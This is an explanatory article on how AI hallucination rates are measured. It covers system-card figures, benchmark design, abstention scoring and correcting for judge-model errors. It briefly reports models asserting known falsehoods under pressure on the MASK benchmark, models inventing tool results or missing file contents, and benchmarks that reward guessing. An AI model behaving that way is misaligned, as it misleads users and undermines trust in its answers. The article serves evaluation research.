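AI developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting their tests of the model's abilities and risks. Some of these tests use prompts that resemble real user traffic, which outside researchers can rarely obtain. But the figures are self-reported, and the developers choose both the prompts and the judge.

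OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations, and a judge model with web access checked the responses. Aigazine, a news site, gives these figures from the system card:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

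Aigazine describes this as a drop of 30 to 40%, but the size depends on which earlier model GPT-5.2 is compared with. It made 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1 but only 27% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 made more incorrect claims than GPT-5, the model it replaced.

The two columns also put a lower bound on the length of the responses. If 0.8% of all claims are incorrect, a response with *N* claims contains 0.008*N* incorrect ones on average. This average can't be lower than 0.058, the share of responses with at least one error, so *N* must be at least about seven. About one response in 17 contains a major error, though a user who reads "0.8%" may expect one in 125.

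These figures are no longer recent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers a much newer model.

Anthropic tests whether Claude invents parts of its input. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one set of 500 prompts asks for work, such as a database query, that requires tools the model doesn't have. Another 500 refer to missing attachments. A model hallucinates if it makes up a tool's result or a file's contents. Standard question-answering benchmarks miss such errors because their questions don't depend on missing tools or files.

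The same system card reports results on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether pressure can make a model assert things it believes to be false. Mythos Preview remained honest in 95.4% of cases and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in 90.3%. The failures show that a model under pressure sometimes writes something false even when it recognises the truth.

### Why GPT-5 has such different error rates

Several tests cover GPT-5, although they use different reasoning settings:

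| Test | Error rate | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, without search | About 1% (GPT-5 family) | Claims |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT-like prompts | 1.1% | Claims |
| SimpleQA Verified | 43.7% | All questions |
| AA-Omniscience | 49% (a published hallucination rate of 81%) | All questions |
| HalluHard, without search | 64.8% | Claims in three subjects, responses in programming |

Much of the difference in hallucination rates between benchmarks and deployed models comes from the questions. SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience were designed to include questions that are difficult for leading models, while people often ask ChatGPT about well-known subjects. Even within HalluHard, GPT-5 Thinking's hallucination rate was 41.2% in programming and 87.3% on research papers.

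Long answers also contain easy claims, which lower the error rate. If a model makes nine true claims about how lighthouses work and then gives the wrong year for Tarn Skerry, 10% of its claims are false. On a test that asks only for the year, its error rate is 100%.

HalluHard also applies a stricter standard, counting a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. Some of the 64.8% may therefore be correct statements with the wrong reference. A wrong reference is a serious fault in a legal brief but matters less in casual conversation.

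The contrast is just as large for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with 0.8% on OpenAI's prompts and 38.2% on HalluHard even with search. But the model did better than GPT-5 Thinking on both tests, as incorrect claims fell from 1.1% to 0.8% on OpenAI's prompts and the HalluHard average without search fell from 64.8% to 53.8%. OpenAI's figure is probably the better guide for ordinary questions to ChatGPT, if its judge is accurate. A lawyer who asks the same model for cited case law should expect something closer to HalluHard's result for legal questions, where about one claim in three failed the check.

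## What a valid generative test requires

A generative test estimates how often a model hallucinates in a particular use, such as answering customers' questions about their phone contracts. The estimate can be badly wrong even if every step of the test looks reasonable.

### Prompts and settings from real use

Researchers should draw the prompts from the use they want to describe, ideally at random from real requests. Otherwise the rate describes some other use, and the difference can be large, as GPT-5's results of about 1% to 65% show. Hard prompts are still useful for comparing models. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a phone or computer by looking at its screen. Every agent gets the same error-prone tasks, so the comparison is fair, but the rates probably overstate how often the agents hallucinate in ordinary work.

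The answers must come from the tested model with the instructions, tools and reasoning effort that its users get. Web search alone halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard, so a test without search would overstate the rate for anyone who uses the model with search.

The way the software picks each token also affects how much a model hallucinates. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared five methods on 37 open models. Methods that look for the most probable text produced fewer hallucinations than methods that draw tokens at random, especially when the model had a source to work from. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, ran 43 models at two settings of temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. The models' hallucination rankings at the two settings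 had a correlation of 0.88, so most models kept roughly the same place but some moved. The team also switched off reasoning in every model, so its results may not hold when reasoning is on.

### Fixed topics and free wording

Muhlgay and colleagues built FACTOR partly because models that write freely tend to state common facts. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by fixing the topics and letting the model choose the wording. For example, they could pick 500 lighthouses at random from an official register and ask every model for a short history of each. The sample would include obscure lighthouses such as Tarn Skerry, so a model couldn't fill its answers with facts about famous ones like the lighthouse of Alexandria.

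The model still decides what to mention about Tarn Skerry. Researchers should therefore report how many claims it made and how many facts from a prepared list it got right, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about 500 lighthouses | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| False claims | 500 | 75 |
| Share of claims that are false | 5% | 3% |
| False claims per lighthouse | 1 | 0.15 |
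| Prepared facts stated correctly | 60% | 20% |

Judged by the share of false claims, B looks slightly better than A, but it does much less of the job and may have kept to the easy facts. To compare A and B on identical facts, the researcher can add open questions such as "When did keepers first light Tarn Skerry?", which specify the fact without showing an answer.

The objection also matters less for hallucination than for knowledge. Testing what a model knows requires asking about facts it would otherwise leave out. But if the goal is to find out how many falsehoods users read, the test should count the falsehoods in what the model actually writes, and its tendency to leave facts out is part of the behaviour to measure.

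### What counts as a claim, and what makes it false

The hallucination rate depends on how researchers divide answers into claims. "Tarn Skerry is a lighthouse that keepers first lit in 1859" can count as one false claim, or as one true claim and one false one, which halves the rate. Researchers need to write down a rule for dividing answers before they see them, and apply it to every model. The rule should also cover repetition, since repeating one true claim ten times could otherwise lower a model's rate.

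They also need a rule for which unsupported claims count. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had 11 people label summaries by ten models. The labellers called an unsupported passage "unwanted" if it contradicted the source or was neither supported nor true. They called it "benign" if the source didn't contain it but it was true or sensible enough for a reader to accept, and "questionable" if people might disagree about it. Each summary took the label of its worst passage. The hallucination rate depends on which labels count:

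| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 70% | 80% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes fourth of the ten models by the narrowest rule and shares seventh place by the broadest, because many of its summaries added only harmless details. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo swap first and second place. (The rates are high because the team selected difficult summaries. With about 60 summaries per model, a gap of five percentage points amounts to three summaries.)

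Even experts found the labels hard to apply. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.75 for distinguishing unwanted passages from fully supported summaries, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. Before the labellers discussed their disagreements, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

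A claim that the researcher can't confirm may still be true. Suppose the evidence supports 80 of 100 claims, contradicts six and doesn't cover the other 14. Then between 6% and 20% of the claims are false. Reporting only 20% would count true but obscure details as errors, and reporting only 6% would let a model invent uncheckable details without hurting its score. The researcher should publish both figures or narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the 14. The problem disappears only if the task restricts the model to a supplied source, because any detail missing from the source then counts as a hallucination.

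Answer keys can also be incomplete. For the screen agents, Jin and colleagues started from datasets that record one correct action for each step. They don't count it as a hallucination when an agent reaches the same goal by a different route. They also have experts judge the agent from the screen it saw, because whoever recorded the correct action may have known things the screen didn't show.

### Scoring abstention

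Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, while model B declines half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Errors per question | 40% | 5% |
| Errors per attempt | 40% | 10% |

A test that reports only accuracy ranks model A first, even though it gives eight times as many wrong answers. Errors per question measures the share of users who receive a falsehood, while errors per attempt measures how far users can trust the answers the model gives. Neither is enough without the share of questions the model attempts, because a model can reduce errors per question to zero by declining every question.

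Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the price of an error in the prompt. The model reads that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, that a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, and that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Guessing below the stated threshold therefore loses points. If the two models' answers stayed the same, they would score as follows:

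| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 0 |

B overtakes A once the threshold passes 0.3. (The paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The answers should change with the threshold, though, and a model should decline more questions when the prompt states a threshold of 0.9 than when it states 0.5. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's errors at several thresholds. This is also why Kalai and colleagues insist on stating the threshold in the prompt. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines and one that rarely does can each score best, depending on the penalty chosen, and that choice looks arbitrary. Stating the threshold makes it possible for a single model to be best at every threshold.

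"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends changing the main benchmarks rather than adding new hallucination tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". If wrong answers lose no points, a model with any chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing, and developers who train for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

A test that follows the proposal may underestimate how often a deployed model hallucinates, because real users don't attach a penalty to their questions and the model may be less careful without one. A researcher can run the questions once with users' normal prompts to measure the rate, and again with stated thresholds to test whether the model can withhold uncertain answers when asked.

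Abstention is also harder to recognise in long answers, where a model can hedge, ask the user a question or leave out an uncertain detail. Some automatic measures handle even plain refusals badly. Kulkarni and colleagues found that early Gemma models, which often declined to answer, scored low on a measure that compares the answer with a reference text but high on two measures that look for false content.

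### Judging another model's text

A judge checks text that another model wrote, which is a discriminative task. Judging-format benchmarks are therefore valid for testing judges, as long as the benchmark's texts resemble the ones the judge will see. For example, a judge that has learned to flag long answers would do well on HaluEval but might fail on real summaries.

In 2024, Bao and colleagues tested 12 hallucination detectors against their human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated texts a detector flags and the share of sound texts it passes. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 58%, where guessing would score 50%.

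This result doesn't show that 2024 detectors were close to useless in general, because the team picked summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed, and most of those five were among the 12 it tested. If five detectors split three to two on every text, their average accuracy must be between 40% and 60%, however accurate they are on other texts. The result does show that human checks are most valuable where detectors disagree.

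The rankings of models were also more reliable than the detectors' accuracy would suggest. Vectara's own ranking of these ten models has a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking based on unwanted hallucinations in the human labels. Vectara's staff led the study.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether automatic measures of hallucination agree with people and with each other. On dialogue and question-answering data, GPT-4 as a judge agreed best with human labels, averaging 0.74 on a measure for which guessing gives 0.50 to 0.56. A classifier called Critic scored 0.74 to 0.83 on one collection of dialogues, the kind of text it was trained on, but about 0.5 on HaluEval. Some measures did well on datasets with many hallucinations by labeling everything a hallucination.

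The measures mostly correlated weakly with each other, which affects conclusions about models as well as single texts. With GPT-4 as the judge, larger models consistently hallucinated less, while other measures showed no steady improvement with size, or even a decline. A researcher could have reported opposite findings about the same 37 models by choosing a different measure. The models and the judge date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact scores are out of date.

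Current judges are better but still make many mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and five decision models. A decision model picks a verdict from a fixed list and gives a probability for each option. It writes no text, so it is fast and cheap to run. The table shows each model's balanced accuracy on 9,852 items from six datasets.

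| Kind of error | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 79% | 82% |
| Invents facts or makes claims nobody can verify | 83% | 82% |
| Conflicts with the source or lacks support in it | 83% | 83% |
| Contradicts itself | 73% | 77% |
| Breaks an instruction | 71% | 79% |

Two judges with the same score can make opposite mistakes. On errors about a source, a decision model called pplx wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound texts and missed 31.5% of the hallucinated ones. GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged 28.8% and missed 5.9%. If 10% of a model's answers contained a hallucination, pplx would flag 9.7% of them and GPT-6 Sol 35.3%. The pplx figure is close to the true 10% only because its false alarms and misses happen to nearly cancel out.

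The source of the errors matters here as it does for distractors. In one of the six datasets, GPT-4o had inserted a single factual error into each faulty response, and all six judges were 12 to 18 percentage points better at spotting invented facts than contradicted ones. In another dataset, with errors that ChatGPT and Llama had made themselves, there was no consistent gap. A judge's accuracy on inserted errors may therefore not carry over to natural ones. (The source-based items behind the comparison of pplx and GPT-6 Sol contain natural errors.)

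People need to check a random sample of all the judge's verdicts, including the confident ones. As a judge, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 69% of its wrong verdicts, so checking only the verdicts it was unsure about would miss most of its mistakes.

Jin and colleagues test each candidate judge before using it. The judge must pass an exam, labelled by experts, in which it names the kind of hallucination. Judges that pass then decide only whether an agent hallucinated at all, which is easier, on tasks similar to those in the exam. The team reports each judge's exam score next to the hallucination rate it found. This is good practice, but a single exam score doesn't show whether the judge tends to miss hallucinations or raise false alarms, and a researcher needs the rates of both errors to correct the measured hallucination rate.

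### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let *r* be the true share of false claims, *s* the share of false claims that the judge catches and *c* the share of true claims that it clears. The share it flags is

*f* = *s* · *r* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)

The first part comes from the false claims it catches and the second from its false alarms. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

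Suppose the judge catches 80% of false claims, clears 95% of true ones and flags 12% of the model's claims overall. The estimated rate of false claims is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. Of 1,000 claims, about 93 are false, and the judge catches 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 true claims, for a total of 120. The raw 12% is too high because the judge flags more true claims than it misses false ones.

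Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model accuracy in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent version for failure rates. To estimate *s* and *c*, researchers compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of claims.

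Lee and colleagues also show how to work out the uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimate is

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*² · *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *r*)² · *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*<sub>0</sub>] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

where the judge has checked *n* claims, and people have labelled *m*<sub>1</sub> false claims and *m*<sub>0</sub> true ones. With 2,000 judged claims and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs from about 4% to 15%. Judging more claims would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 true claims on which to measure false alarms. Using about 170 true claims and 30 false ones, with the same 200 labels, would reduce the margin from 5.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

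False alarms make low hallucination rates especially hard to measure. The judge in this example would flag 5% of claims even if the model never wrote a falsehood. If the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the flagged share rises only from 5.75% to 6.5%. A very low flagged share rules out a high false-alarm rate, but the judge may still miss many false claims. OpenAI's judge flagged 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims as incorrect, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.8% of the true ones. But if it caught only half of the false claims, the real rate could be as high as 1.6%.

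Lee and colleagues show that researchers can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every tested model, even if the models have very different hallucination rates, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether the claim is true. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail badly. He measures a judge's quality by Youden's *J*, the denominator of the correction formula (*s* + *c* − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B.

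This can reverse a comparison. Suppose 10% of model A's claims and 12% of model B's are false. The judge accepts 95% of the true claims from both models, but it flags 80% of A's false claims and only 50% of B's, perhaps because B makes the same errors as the judge. It therefore flags 12.5% of all A's claims and 10.4% of B's. A researcher who corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on A gets 10% for A and 7.2% for B, and wrongly concludes that B is more accurate. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in his biology data, with an interval narrow enough to look convincing. In some of his simulations, using the same correction for both models produced a larger error than using no correction.

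The remedy is to have people label a sample of each tested model's claims. This is expensive, but Fiedler argues that researchers need at least some of these labels anyway to find out whether sharing the error rates would be safe.

### How many prompts are enough

A test with too few prompts ranks models largely by luck. Tang and colleagues gave 79 models the same 80 prompts, with one answer per prompt, and scored each answer for hallucination and for imagination, meaning new content that the prompt allows. Among the 58 models with a complete set of answers, differences between prompts explained 74.5% of the variation in imagination scores, and differences between models explained 0.41%. The team could tell apart only 54 of the 1,653 pairs of models (3.3%), even when they compared scores prompt by prompt to remove differences in difficulty. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell any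 pair apart.

These figures are for imagination, and the hallucination scores were more reliable. The measure of reliability is

*G* = *V*<sub>m</sub> / (*V*<sub>m</sub> + *V*<sub>r</sub>/*n*)

where *V*<sub>m</sub> is the variance between models, *V*<sub>r</sub> is what remains after accounting for models and prompts, and *n* is the number of prompts. A value of 1 would mean that a new set of similar prompts would order the models in the same way. With 80 prompts, *G* was 0.57 for imagination and 0.77 for hallucination. The published reliabilities imply that models explained about 2.4% of the variance in hallucination scores and prompts about 39%. To raise *G* to 0.9, the team would need about 220 prompts.

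Telling apart two models with similar hallucination rates takes many questions. If one model hallucinates on 10% of questions and another on 8%, a researcher needs about 3,200 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both models the same questions usually lowers that number.

Long answers don't solve the problem by supplying more claims, because claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together. A model that confuses Tarn Skerry with another lighthouse may get the year, the engineer and the height wrong at once. If each answer contains *k* claims whose correctness has a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* claims carry only as much information as

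*N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For 1,000 claims from 50 answers, with a correlation of 0.2, that is about 208. Researchers should therefore spend their budget on more prompts before checking more claims per answer.

### Validating a choosing test against a generative one

A cheap multiple-choice test can be worth having once someone has shown that it predicts the results of a generative test. It saves less money than it used to, because language models can now judge generated answers cheaply. Liu, Xue and colleagues paid about $11 for GPT-6 Sol to judge 2,675 answers against their sources, and 9 cents for pplx to do the same. Human labels are still the main expense, so validating a multiple-choice test is worth the cost if researchers will use it on many later models.

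1. **Decide what the test is for, and set a pass mark.** Ranking models might require a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the generative test, while estimating a rate might require an error of no more than two percentage points. Researchers should fix the mark before they see any results.

2. **Measure free writing first.** Take at least 20 models of similar ability, since almost any test can separate strong models from weak ones. Ask them all the same 1,000 or more open questions from the intended use, with their normal settings. Count abstentions separately, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model.

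3. **Write the distractors from real errors.** Use the false answers that half of the models wrote, and keep the other half of the models for the trial. Match the options in length and style, and check for remaining cues by hiding the questions.

4. **Give the choosing test to the models kept for the trial.** For each, work out the coverage of its own errors, which needs to be similar for every model.

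5. **Compare the results question by question within each model.** Suppose a model fails 120 of 1,000 choosing items and hallucinates on 100 of those questions when it writes, but also hallucinates on 150 of the 880 it passed. The choosing test clearly predicts something, since the model hallucinates on 83% of the questions it failed and 17% of those it passed. It still gives a failure rate of 12% for a model that hallucinates 25% of the time, so it could be fit for ranking but not for estimating a rate.

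6. **Compare the rankings, with their uncertainty.** A rank correlation of 0.8 across 20 models is compatible with a true value between about 0.55 and 0.92. Noise in the generative test also limits how high the correlation can go. If its reliability is 0.77, even a perfect choosing test can't be expected to exceed about 0.87.

7. **Change one model and run both tests again.** Train or steer it to hallucinate less, or use its successor. If only the choosing score improves, developers could raise that score without reducing the falsehoods that users read.

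8. **Repeat the comparison on new models.** Their errors may no longer match the distractors, and their training data may include the test. A small generative check on each new generation, with a few hundred open questions, would show whether the choosing test still predicts what the models write.
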